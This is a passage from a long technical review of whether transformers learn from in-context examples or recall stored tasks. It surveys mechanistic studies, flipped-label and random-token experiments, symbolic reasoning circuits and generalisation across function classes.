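To check whether the trained networks divide in this way, Hagiwara measured the correlation between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer's normalisation. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. One of these two produced the most accurate network, with an average squared difference of 0.000058 from the least-squares answer. A regression on the terms of the formula reproduced this network's output almost perfectly, with coefficients very close to 1, 1 and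 −1. The network still spread the calculation over its final activations differently from the construction. Hagiwara attributes this to the many equivalent ways of writing the same function in linear attention.

The other eight runs are harder to explain. One had a correlation of only 0.35 and still reached an error of 0.000095. In the earlier version of the study, which did not mask the query out of the averages, the most accurate run had a correlation of about 0.5. Hagiwara concludes that there must be another mechanism and leaves it for future work.

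The networks may not need to divide. With 50 standard normal inputs, V nearly always lies between about 0.5 and 1.6, and a few multiplications and additions approximate 1/V well over such a short range. Four steps of gradient descent, which involve no division, had an error of 0.000061, practically the same as the best network's. Hagiwara doubts that two layers can perform four gradient steps, but they might be able to perform other approximations. Testing the ten networks on prompts with a much larger V would help show whether they divide or approximate, because only a network that divides should stay accurate.

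### Circuits for recall and for inference

The evidence goes further for Markov chains, because Gibson and colleagues traced which parts of a two-layer transformer produce its predictions and then swapped their contents. They removed one connection at a time by replacing the vector it carried with an average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks limited to slightly modified versions of the circuits they found kept much of their performance.

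Inference from pairs uses an induction head. In the sequence A B A B A B A, the head finds the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, A. All of them are B, so the network predicts B. If those states had differed, the network would have averaged them, which gives the observed frequency of each next state.

This circuit is a form of lookup, since it finds matching examples and averages their outcomes. It is also a nearly optimal way to learn a new chain. Exact matches are common with only ten states, so lookup avoids the difficulties it has with regression in 20 dimensions. Whether copying from the prompt counts as a crude heuristic or a proper learning algorithm therefore depends on the task.

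Recall from pairs starts in the same way, with a first layer that looks at the previous state. The rest is different:

1. The part of the first layer that processes each position by itself turns every pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
2. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches. It averages these vectors over the whole sequence.
3. The last part of the network combines the average with the current state and produces the stored probabilities for the chain.

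Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector and the circuit a task recognition head. The first step must be nonlinear. Otherwise the average would depend only on how often each state appears, and the network couldn't distinguish a repeating A A B B from a repeating A B A B.

The main intervention ran the network on a sequence from one chain but replaced its task vector with the vector from another chain. The network then predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities, although every state in its input came from the first. The probing results lack this kind of test, which shows that the network uses the vector to select which chain to apply. By the end of training, the task vectors contained nearly all the information needed to identify the chain, and they seemed to encode how probable each stored chain was, as task recall requires, rather than the pair counts themselves.

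Gibson and colleagues also explain how the induction head forms during training. In their random chains, a state is slightly more likely than usual to return two steps later, which creates a small initial training signal for the first layer to attend to the previous state. To test this in a simplified transformer, they removed the correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence. Attention to the previous state had grown steadily from the start with the correlation, but without it, attention grew with the square of training time and the circuit still formed, but later.

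A circuit's general design does not always indicate whether it recalls stored chains or infers new ones. Gibson and colleagues show that the averaging design can also infer new chains if the network has the right dimensions. An average of pair vectors can in principle carry the pair counts as well as the identity of a stored chain. To tell recall from inference, researchers therefore need to check what the vector encodes and how changing it affects the network's behavior.

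### Mesa-optimisation

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself runs an optimiser. Training, the base optimiser, adjusts the weights, and the model then runs a second optimisation with its own objective. The induction head only counts, so it isn't obviously a mesa-optimiser. A network that performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt would be one, with the squared error on those examples as its objective. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers for this reason.

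*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The hypothesis is that this training produces a gradient-based optimiser inside the network. As the network reads a sequence, it would fit a small temporary model to the items so far and use that model to predict the next one. The temporary model and its learning rule would be by-products of training that nobody designed. The paper first proves, again by construction, that linear transformers can perform such optimisation, and then looks for it in trained networks.

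Blaine was excited by the claim at first and disappointed after reading the 2022 paper closely. The post accepts that a single layer of linear attention learns a step of gradient descent, and objects to extending this to models like GPT:

- **The architecture is different.** The near-perfect match holds for linear attention. With the exponential, which real models use, the agreement is visibly worse.
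- **GD++ may be a convenient fit.** Plain gradient descent didn't match the deeper networks, and the replacement has extra numbers to adjust until it does.
- **The task is different.** The regression prompts contain everything that the network needs, whereas a language model that continues a list of capitals has to know them already.
- **The training is different.** The regression networks train on nothing but in-context learning, while GPT's developers trained it to predict text and got in-context learning as a side effect.

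Von Oswald and colleagues partly address this criticism in their 2022 paper. They expect their results to "only explain a limited part of a complex process", and say that gradient descent may be one of many methods behind in-context learning. They are more confident about the architecture, reporting that networks with ordinary attention still learn well and still resemble their construction, though less closely. They conclude that gradient-based learning can explain these networks too. They also show that layers which process each position separately can transform the inputs first, so that gradient descent on a linear model can fit curves such as sine waves.

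A network could carry out gradient descent approximately, so Blaine is too strict in treating an imperfect match as proof that it isn't using the method. But the match gets worse as the networks become more like GPT, so it is a poor basis for a claim about GPT. Fu and colleagues partly answer the objection about linear attention, because their 12-layer networks use the exponential and still improve their predictions layer by layer. They don't answer the objections about task and training, because those networks are also trained only on regression.

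*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) compares the constructions with the weights of real language models. The constructions need most weights to be exactly zero, and real models have far fewer zeros. Real models' weights also keep changing throughout training and never settle on the specific values the constructions require. This makes it unlikely that language models contain these constructions. It is weaker evidence against in-context gradient descent in general, because very different weights can compute the same function.

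### An identity that holds for every prompt

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe in-context learning as a change to the weights that never actually takes place. In a transformer block, an attention layer passes a vector to a small network whose first step is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the vector that attention produces from the query alone, and a + δ the vector it produces when the prompt also contains examples. The examples then have exactly the same effect as removing them and adding to W the matrix

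ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The proof is that multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖², and so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). If W is the identity and the examples change a from (1, 0) to (1, 2), then W + ΔW is the matrix that adds twice the first entry of a vector to the second. ΔW has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix, and is the smallest change that has the required effect. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the examples one at a time produces a series of changes that looks like gradient descent.

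The formula requires only that a is not zero. As Dherin and colleagues point out, it therefore holds for a prompt of random words and for an untrained network with random weights. An untrained network doesn't get better at anything when it receives more examples, yet its prompt "updates its weights" in the same sense, so the formula can't be evidence that a particular network learns.

The resemblance to gradient descent is no better as evidence, because any series of changes to a matrix is gradient descent on some loss. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this too, and say that the informative part is the form of each change, which measures how much one more token alters the output of attention. Blaine similarly objects that a paper by Dai and colleagues makes every linear attention layer a gradient step by definition, because it rewrites linear attention as a "meta-gradient update".

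The formula also gives a different ΔW for each query, because *a* depends on the query. Ordinary training produces one set of weights for all later inputs, but this update has to be recalculated for each new query, which requires running the network with the examples in place.

The identity could still be useful for measuring what networks do. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues show that the implied update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues. They also compare the implied updates of trained regression networks with ordinary fine-tuning and report that the two follow similar paths. This result counts as evidence because the paths could have differed. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula so that it applies to models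 trained on language, but leaves that analysis to future work. A good control would be to calculate the same updates in an untrained copy of the model. The formula also holds there, but the updates should not reduce the error on a new query.

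## Do language models trained on text learn from examples or recall what they know?

The regression networks trained only on prompts of input-output pairs, while lists of worked examples are rare in the ordinary text that language models learn from. Language models may still acquire a similar learning procedure, but the regression results don't show that they do. Garg and colleagues left open how a large language model's success on a task relates to its training data.

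A text model's training data may also have included the test material, a problem known as contamination. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) cite a report that found contamination levels of 1 to 45 per cent in widely used benchmarks.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect recall. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) treats pretraining text as a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that, under mild assumptions, a model can efficiently pick up these tasks from a prompt, even if the prompt looks very different from the training text. In this analysis, the examples identify the task more than they teach it. This follows partly from the setup, since the theorem covers only tasks that pretraining contained.

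Experiments are needed to show what happens with other tasks. Most of the detailed ones used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and several needed public weights or saved copies from different stages of training. Model size changes some of the results considerably, so the scores below 100 per cent are not limits on what current frontier models can do.

### Random and flipped labels

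The early dispute was about prompts with wrong labels, such as this one:

```
a great movie → negative
terrible film → positive
a smile on your face →
```

A model answers "positive" if it recalls ordinary sentiment classification and "negative" if it follows the examples. The table gives the expected accuracy in each case, measured against the true sentiment.

| Labels in the examples | Model that ignores them | Model that relies on them alone |
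|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50 per cent |
| Flipped | High | Close to zero |

Min and colleagues (2022) found that randomly labeling the examples in a prompt often did little harm to performance, which suggested that models were ignoring the labels. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that larger models followed flipped labels, while smaller ones kept to the labels' usual meanings. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) contrast the view of Xie and colleagues, who likened in-context learning to a general-purpose learning algorithm, with that of Min and colleagues, who argued that it does not even learn how labels relate to inputs.

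The two experimental results are compatible if the model combines the examples with a strong prior. Suppose its prior covers only the ordinary labelling and the flipped one, with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the ordinary one and a 25 per cent chance that any given label is wrong. Each ordinary label then triples the odds (0.75/0.25), and each flipped label divides them by three. Seven flipped labels reduce the odds to about 0.46 to 1, so the model switches to the flipped labelling. Sixteen random labels mostly cancel out, so they would make it switch in only about 4 per cent of prompts.

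This imaginary model follows flipped labels and is hardly affected by random ones, but it only chooses between two stored labellings, which is task recall. Following flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn a new task. The model can already classify film reviews, so the examples only have to indicate that the two labels are swapped.

Correct labels are even less informative. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the answers of small language models with and without eight correctly labelled examples. On one set of film reviews, the model was right on 92.5 per cent with examples, and on 86.4 per cent both with and without them. It therefore had little left to learn from the examples.

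The study concludes that examples refine a model's existing predictions rather than replace them. This fits the film reviews but not a second dataset, QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. On QQP, the examples raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, and the model kept its original answer in only 34.9 per cent of cases. The examples changed almost two thirds of the answers, which is more than refinement, although they may have done so by clarifying what the labels meant.

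### Switching back and forth during pretraining

Whether a model follows flipped labels can also depend on exactly when its training stops. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used OLMo3 (7 or 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 or 70 billion) because the developers of both have released their checkpoints and training data. They flipped the labels in eight datasets: four on the sentiment of reviews and poems, two on question topics and two on emotions in short texts. Each prompt contained 24 to 100 examples.

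With correct labels, accuracy was stable across pretraining. With flipped labels, the models repeatedly switched between following the examples and keeping to the labels' usual meanings. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the small models consistently kept to the usual meanings, while the large ones often followed the examples. But larger models had no advantage at equal training compute, so part of the effect of size may come from their additional training compute.

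The most striking swing came in a different test, on prompts like this:

```
8 − 7 = 1
1 + 1 = 2
192 − 189 = 3
68 − 60 =
```

The answers happen to count upwards, so a model can either continue the count with 4 or do the subtraction and answer 8. OLMo3-32B was right 81 per cent of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Each interval added less than 1 per cent to the training so far.

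Wen and colleagues call the answer 4 parrot-like and the answer 8 intelligent. These descriptions could almost be swapped when the question is whether a model learns or recalls, because a model that answers 4 has found a pattern in the examples and continued it, while one that answers 8 may simply have recognised subtraction. The flipped-label tests are more relevant to this question because their examples contradict what the model already knows.

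The swings are not ordinary training noise. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, even with a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which kind dominates. In a small trial with the counting test, they continued training on data chosen to favour one behaviour or the other, and the model settled into that behaviour, whereas with randomly chosen data it kept switching. This supports their claim about the data, but it doesn't show that the circuits compete for capacity.

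Small networks trained on artificial tasks also lose in-context learning, but Singh and colleagues saw it fade without returning, and the trade-off between fit and complexity predicts a single switch. Repeated reversals after trillions of tokens fit neither pattern.

If a language model used one general procedure to learn from prompts, and that procedure appeared and disappeared, performance on all eight datasets should rise and fall together. The correlation between the sentiment datasets and the topic datasets was near zero. Even between IMDB and SST-2, which are both sets of film reviews, it was only 0.43. Performance on paraphrased versions of the same dataset did rise and fall together, which suggests that superficial cues matter a lot. Wen and colleagues note that the long IMDB reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which pull a model back towards the usual labels. Correlations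 were higher in the larger models, so these may rely more on a shared mechanism.

### Patterns of random tokens

Niu and colleagues built four puzzles from random tokens, so that no model could have memorised the answers. They tested the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts for each puzzle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

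| Task | Setting | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated pattern | 10-token pattern | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Complete it despite different random tokens inserted each time | 10 inserted tokens | 45.2 | 70.7 |
| Copy the token at a fixed position in a list of four | First | 61.9 | 77.8 |
| | Second | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| | Third | 23.3 | 29.7 |
| | Last | 62.6 | 90.1 |
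| Give the label that goes with a token in the list | No distracting tokens | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| | 10 distracting tokens | 65.7 | 66.9 |

In the position task, for instance, the examples might be "40 ids node → ids" and "Tim crane yes → crane". Given "total mark Yolk", the model should then answer "mark".

Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored above 90 per cent on repeated patterns of random tokens, whether the pattern was 5, 10 or 20 tokens long. Memory of the training data alone cannot explain these scores. Because the tokens are random, information about which ones tend to occur together would not help a model predict the right one.

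The results don't fit a symbolic algorithm either, meaning one that applies a rule in the same way whatever the symbols are. Such an algorithm would copy the second token of a list as easily as the first. The largest Pythia model got the second token right 22.4 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from picking one of the four tokens at random. Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, scored 87.8 per cent on the first token and 99.1 per cent on the last, but only 40.0 and 33.8 per cent on the second and third.

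The models were also less accurate with rare tokens. Counting every token in the training data would have taken too much computing power, so Niu and colleagues used a token's number in the model's vocabulary to estimate its rarity. The usual method of building a vocabulary adds common character sequences first, so higher numbers generally mean rarer tokens. The researchers divided the vocabulary into ranges of 1,000 tokens and repeated the pattern-completion test with each range. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 for the largest model. The models did best on common whole words, with an accuracy of 98.6 to 99.9 per cent.

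The difference between common and rare tokens was greatest after about 1,000 training steps, when the ability first appeared. It shrank until about step 20,000, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 143,000. Because the difference was also similar across model sizes, Niu and colleagues conclude that more scale is unlikely to remove it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, though their Llama results are consistent with it.

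They present the effect of rare tokens as refuting Olsson and colleagues' claim that models complete such patterns regardless of which tokens they contain. It does refute the claim as worded, but a general copying procedure could still be at work. Such a procedure has to recognise each token and reproduce it, and training gives models few chances to learn either for rare tokens. The same uncertainty arose with regression networks that had never learned to encode some of their input directions. Testing how well the models repeat rare tokens outside any pattern could show whether this explains the drop in performance. The results on list positions are stronger evidence against a symbolic algorithm, since those lists contained common words.

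Niu and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can override stored facts. If Canada and Germany swap capitals and Canada's is now Berlin, Germany's must be Ottawa, a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. To answer, a model has to recall that Ottawa is Canada's real capital and then assign it to Germany, which contradicts its training. Accuracy on this task fluctuated heavily during pretraining, and Wen and colleagues later found a similar pattern with flipped labels.

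Text models can also learn new probabilities from a prompt. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) gives them sequences from hidden Markov models, in which each symbol depends on a hidden state that changes according to fixed probabilities. When the sequences were not too random and the states mixed quickly, the language models predicted about as well as the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method that was given the true probabilities, even though the language models had only the sequence. For easy sequences, counting which symbols tend to follow which, as an induction head can, may be enough. That would still be learning from the prompt, but with a very simple method.

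### A formal definition, and nine tasks

Whether any of this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) starts from a version of PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), a standard framework in the theory of machine learning. A learner sees labelled examples from one distribution, P, and has to classify new cases from another, Q. It has learned the task if

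error on the new cases ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

for any choice of P and Q, where ε and δ are both below one half. Nothing in this definition requires the learner to change any weights, so a frozen language model with examples in its prompt can qualify. Whether it keeps its error below the limit is a matter for experiment.

The definition is stricter than the usual one, under which the examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. It is closer to the distribution-independent learning of Naim and colleagues. Many conventional methods do not meet this stricter standard. In de Wynter's experiments, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction lost accuracy when the distribution changed.

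The experiments tested four models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, each of which made about 1.89 million predictions. The nine tasks used strings, grids and arbitrary symbols, with as little natural language as possible. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and some also described the task or asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the cases, so a model that had learned the true rule should score about 95 per cent. The table shows percentage accuracy on six of the tasks.

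| Task | Average over models, best prompt | Best single model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Do these operations on a stack give this result? | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63 | 70 | – |
| What balance is left in the vending machine? | 16 | 20 | – |

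The averages for the stack and reversal tasks cover fewer than four models. All the tasks but the last are yes-or-no questions with balanced test sets, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The conventional methods trained on 2,000 cases, at least 20 times as many as the language models saw in a prompt, which makes the language models' results look rather better than the table suggests.

More examples generally helped. In seven of the nine tasks, average performance was best with 50 or 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. The largest gains were in prompts without a sensible description of the task. Replacing the description with random words hurt performance when there were few examples, but with enough examples these prompts did nearly as well as the normal ones. This fits a simple probabilistic model of the prompt in which the description contributes one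 factor to the answer's probability and each example contributes another, so enough examples outweigh the description.

However, some of the improvement came from learning how to format answers rather than from learning the rule. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and prompts with only two examples and no description often produced such answers.

Another result weakens the case that GPT-4o learned the rules from the examples. When every example in the prompt was labelled negative, its average accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary examples. Such examples give very little information about what separates positive from negative cases. Most prompt styles also described the task, so GPT-4o may have taken the rule from the description and used the examples mainly as a guide to the format. The results varied more in this condition, and de Wynter tested it on only one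 model.

Accuracy also fell, on average, as the new cases became less like the examples. It fell most steeply with chain of thought, although that was the best prompt style in four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it, because models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt that may not hold elsewhere. However, the average declines were small, and for chain of thought the spread of the declines was larger than their average.

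The differences between similar tasks were much larger. Finding "abcabb" in a string and checking a route through a maze both belong to the class of problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, yet the best average accuracy was 94 per cent on the first and 63 per cent on the second. This gap doesn't rule out a general-purpose learner, because tasks in the same class can differ in how hard they are to learn from 100 examples, and a maze written out as text is harder to read than a short string. The vending-machine balance is a clearer failure, because accuracy hardly improved however many examples the prompt contained.

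All four models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the experimenter cannot control their built-in chain of thought. De Wynter predicts that they would do better on these tasks but still be sensitive to distribution shifts and inconsistent from task to task.

### A circuit for abstract rules

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model applies an abstract rule or a mixture of token statistics, so Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside. Their main task used sequences of three random tokens that follow either the pattern ABA or the pattern ABB:

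```
iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe
```

Here the pattern is ABA, so the missing token is "ks". With two examples, Llama-3.1 70B got 95 per cent of such prompts right. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens in each example and record the role that each one plays, A or B.
2. In intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing token.
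3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished line and copy it.

To find the heads, the researchers copied activity from one prompt into another. Suppose an example reads "iac ilege iac" in the first prompt and "ilege iac iac" in the second. Both end with the same token, but "iac" is the A of an ABA pattern in the first and the B of an ABB pattern in the second. When the researchers copied the output of certain early heads at that token, the model shifted towards the answer for the other rule, "ixe" instead of "ks". This would not have happened if the output carried only the token's identity.

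They also disabled heads, starting with those that had the largest effect. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas in the control tests they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to produce the same drop. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt found to matter most for in-context learning (the correlation between the two scores was 0.86), but had little overlap with ordinary induction heads (0.11).

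This is much better evidence of an abstract procedure than accuracy on the task. The procedure isn't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still carried some information about the particular tokens. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98 per cent accurate on a completely different set, so part of each output must represent the rule independently of the tokens. A circuit like this could work well with most tokens and still make more mistakes with rare ones, as the Pythia models did.

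Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. All but the GPT-2 models, which also did badly on the task, had the three types of head. The same three stages appeared in letter-string and word analogies, but the heads used for word analogies differed considerably from those used for other tasks, and even from one word relation to another. The overall strategy seems to be general, though some of the heads that carry it out are specialised.

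More examples appear to strengthen this circuit rather than create it. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages in three families of models as the number of examples grew. The circuit was already working when accuracy was still low, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Wessel also copied activity from prompts with more examples into prompts with fewer. This raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one. In another version of the paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel adds that copying activity from the induction stage raised accuracy even when the two prompts shared no tokens.

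Since the weights are frozen, the circuit must in some sense exist before the first example. Wessel's more informative result is that a signal representing the rule can replace the examples. Adding a suitable function vector to a prompt without examples raised accuracy to up to 86 per cent, as long as the retrieval stage was intact. So the model can apply a rule to new tokens once it has the signal, which the examples normally supply. This result fits both learning the rule from the prompt and selecting it from patterns the model already knows. Because repetitions like ABA and ABB are common in text, the experiments show that the model can handle new tokens, but they don't show that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of rule.

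In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle to find out where such circuits come from. At the third token of the example, they replaced the average activity for role A with that for role B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network switched to the other rule's answer, which they call the flip rate. The flip rate was near zero after training on 200 different sequences and reached 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it was 5 per cent with two rules and 95 per cent with ten.

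Networks could reach high accuracy without an abstract mechanism. In one series of runs, Li and Webb made some tokens appear only as A and others only as B, so that a network could learn each token's role instead of comparing tokens. When every token had a fixed role, the networks scored close to 100 per cent on familiar data, but their flip rate fell to almost zero. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed.

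With small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued long after accuracy was high. These networks learned a shortcut first and an abstract method later, the opposite order from the networks that learned new tasks first and relied on recall later. Architecture mattered much less than data. The same signs of an abstract mechanism appeared in transformers without some of their usual features, and even in multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention.

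The small transformers had symbol abstraction heads like those in language models. Language models then apply the rule with induction and retrieval heads, whereas the small transformers stored the two tokens of the unfinished line in separate directions and rotated these so that the right token reached the output. Text has a large vocabulary and many rules, so it is plausible that ordinary pretraining favours abstract mechanisms for the same reason, though not necessarily the same mechanisms.

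## How general are the learning procedures that have been found?

No procedure learns well on every possible task, so a procedure can only be general over some range of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) attributes one version to Wolpert and Schaffer: averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen cases right. Suppose there are only four possible inputs, and the examples give the labels of three. Half of the labellings that fit those three label the fourth input "yes" and half label it "no", so any answer is right half the time. A learner that beats 50 per cent on some problems must therefore fall below it on others.

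The no free lunch theorem allows a learner to be very broad, although people often use it to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists, according to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). The theorem gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in 500,000 strings of random bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are highly compressible and share much of their structure, so a single learner that favours simple patterns could do well on very different real problems. Even networks designed for photographs picked up patterns in tables about airline delays. Any claim of generality still has to state the range of tasks it covers.

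### Sparse functions, decision trees and small networks

Garg and colleagues also pretrained transformers on three harder classes of function, each with 20 input variables, and tested them on new functions from the same class. The table compares the transformers' normalised errors with those of standard methods.

| Function class | Examples | Transformer | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with only 3 non-zero weights | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
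| Decision trees with 4 levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| The same trees, with XGBoost given only the inputs' signs | 100 | 0.12 | 0.31 (XGBoost) |
| Two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a similar network trained on the examples) |

On sparse linear functions, the transformer clearly makes use of the zeros, because ordinary least squares would have an error of 0.5 with ten examples. The transformer is still far from the best possible method. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three variables out of 20, and with four noiseless examples, practically only the right choice fits exactly. A program that tried every choice would need only four examples to predict perfectly.

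The result on decision trees is the most impressive. Each tree checks whether a certain variable is positive, then another, and after four checks arrives at one of 16 values. XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small trees, had five times the transformer's error.

The transformer's large lead over XGBoost suggests specialisation. XGBoost has to learn from the examples where to split each variable, and it doesn't assume that the true function is a single tree with four full levels. In pretraining, every split was at zero, every tree had four levels and the outputs had no noise, so training could build all of these facts into the transformer's weights. When Garg and colleagues gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, which removes the need to search for split points, its error halved. The other facts may explain much of the remaining gap. To measure how much the transformer depends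 on splits being at zero, it could be tested on trees that split at 1, which XGBoost would handle with little trouble.

Little is known about efficient ways to learn decision trees, so Garg and colleagues see an opportunity in working out what the transformer does. Doing so might reveal a new algorithm that needs fewer examples, which could be very useful even if it works only for trees of this kind.

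The transformer pretrained on two-layer networks also learned linear functions, which it had not been trained on. Its error was 0.34 with 20 examples, 0.05 with 50 and 0.01 with 100. A two-layer network trained on the same examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003.

This transfer is a smaller step than it sounds. Each hidden unit in these networks computes max(0, z) for some weighted sum z of the inputs, and

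max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2

The first term is linear. With the random weights that Garg and colleagues used, the linear terms account for half of the functions' average squared size, and a constant accounts for another 32 per cent. Given enough examples, a straight-line fit with a constant would leave an error of only about 0.18. The transformer was trained on functions that were already mostly linear, and in the new test it had to learn that the curved part was missing.

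### Choosing a function class and combining two

A model that can learn several function classes might simply contain several specialised learners and a way of choosing between them. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested this by pretraining transformers, the same size as Garg and colleagues' main network, on about a billion prompts. In one mixture, half the prompts came from ordinary linear functions of 20 variables and half from linear functions with only two non-zero weights.

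The mixed model did about as well on each class as a model pretrained on that class alone, which makes sense because telling two equally common classes apart takes only one bit of information. In the main comparison it had 16 examples, too few to determine an ordinary linear function. Bai and colleagues' constructions had already shown that transformers can represent a choice between classes. Models pretrained on only one of the two classes did badly on the other, even though both classes are linear.

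Yadlowsky and colleagues then pretrained a model on straight lines and cosine waves of one variable and tested it on weighted sums of the two, such as

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 cos(2πx)

The model predicted well for a line or a wave alone, and reasonably well when one dominated the sum. When both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic. It also failed on waves with frequencies that were extremely rare in pretraining. The average frequency was 1, and at most about 100 of the billion prompts had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well pretraining covers the possible functions than on any built-in ability to generalise.

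The failure on sums is consistent with a learner that treats every prompt as either a line or a wave. No single line or wave passes through all the examples of a sum, and pretraining never rewarded any particular response to that situation. A model pretrained only on lines gave more sensible predictions, close to the line of best fit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found the same tendency in 20 dimensions. They pretrained separate models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other classes. Given enough examples, each model's error approached the error of a function from its pretraining class fitted by gradient descent. They rightly treat this as a limit on in-context learning, but least squares has a similar limit, since it can fit a straight line to curved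 data. The result therefore supports the view that these models contain real learning procedures that can fit only certain kinds of function.

A later experiment suggests that a small change in pretraining can move this limit a long way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, pretrained two models on four kinds of wave, sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random number. The fifth class was sin 3x for one model and sums of sin x and sin 2x for the other. The table shows their average squared errors with 31 to 40 examples.

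| Test functions | No sums in pretraining | One kind of sum in pretraining | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single waves | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| All four waves together | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |
| Average over all sums | 0.049 | 0.0015 | 0.156 |

The model trained without sums failed much as Yadlowsky and colleagues would expect. The model trained with one kind of sum could also handle kinds it had never seen, including sums of all four waves. This is hard to explain as recall or as a choice among five separate learners.

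Any sum of these waves has the form a₁ sin x + a₂ cos x + a₃ sin 2x + a₄ cos 2x, so fitting it is linear regression with four unknown coefficients. The model trained without sums could assume that only one coefficient was non-zero. Training on one kind of sum was enough to break that assumption, much as a wide enough cap of pretraining tasks did in Goddard and colleagues' experiments. But the second model's average error on sums was still about 36 times its error on single waves. Products were harder than sums. With 11 to 20 examples, seeing one kind of sum in training reduced the average error on sums 15-fold, whereas seeing one kind of product reduced the average error on products by only a little more than half.

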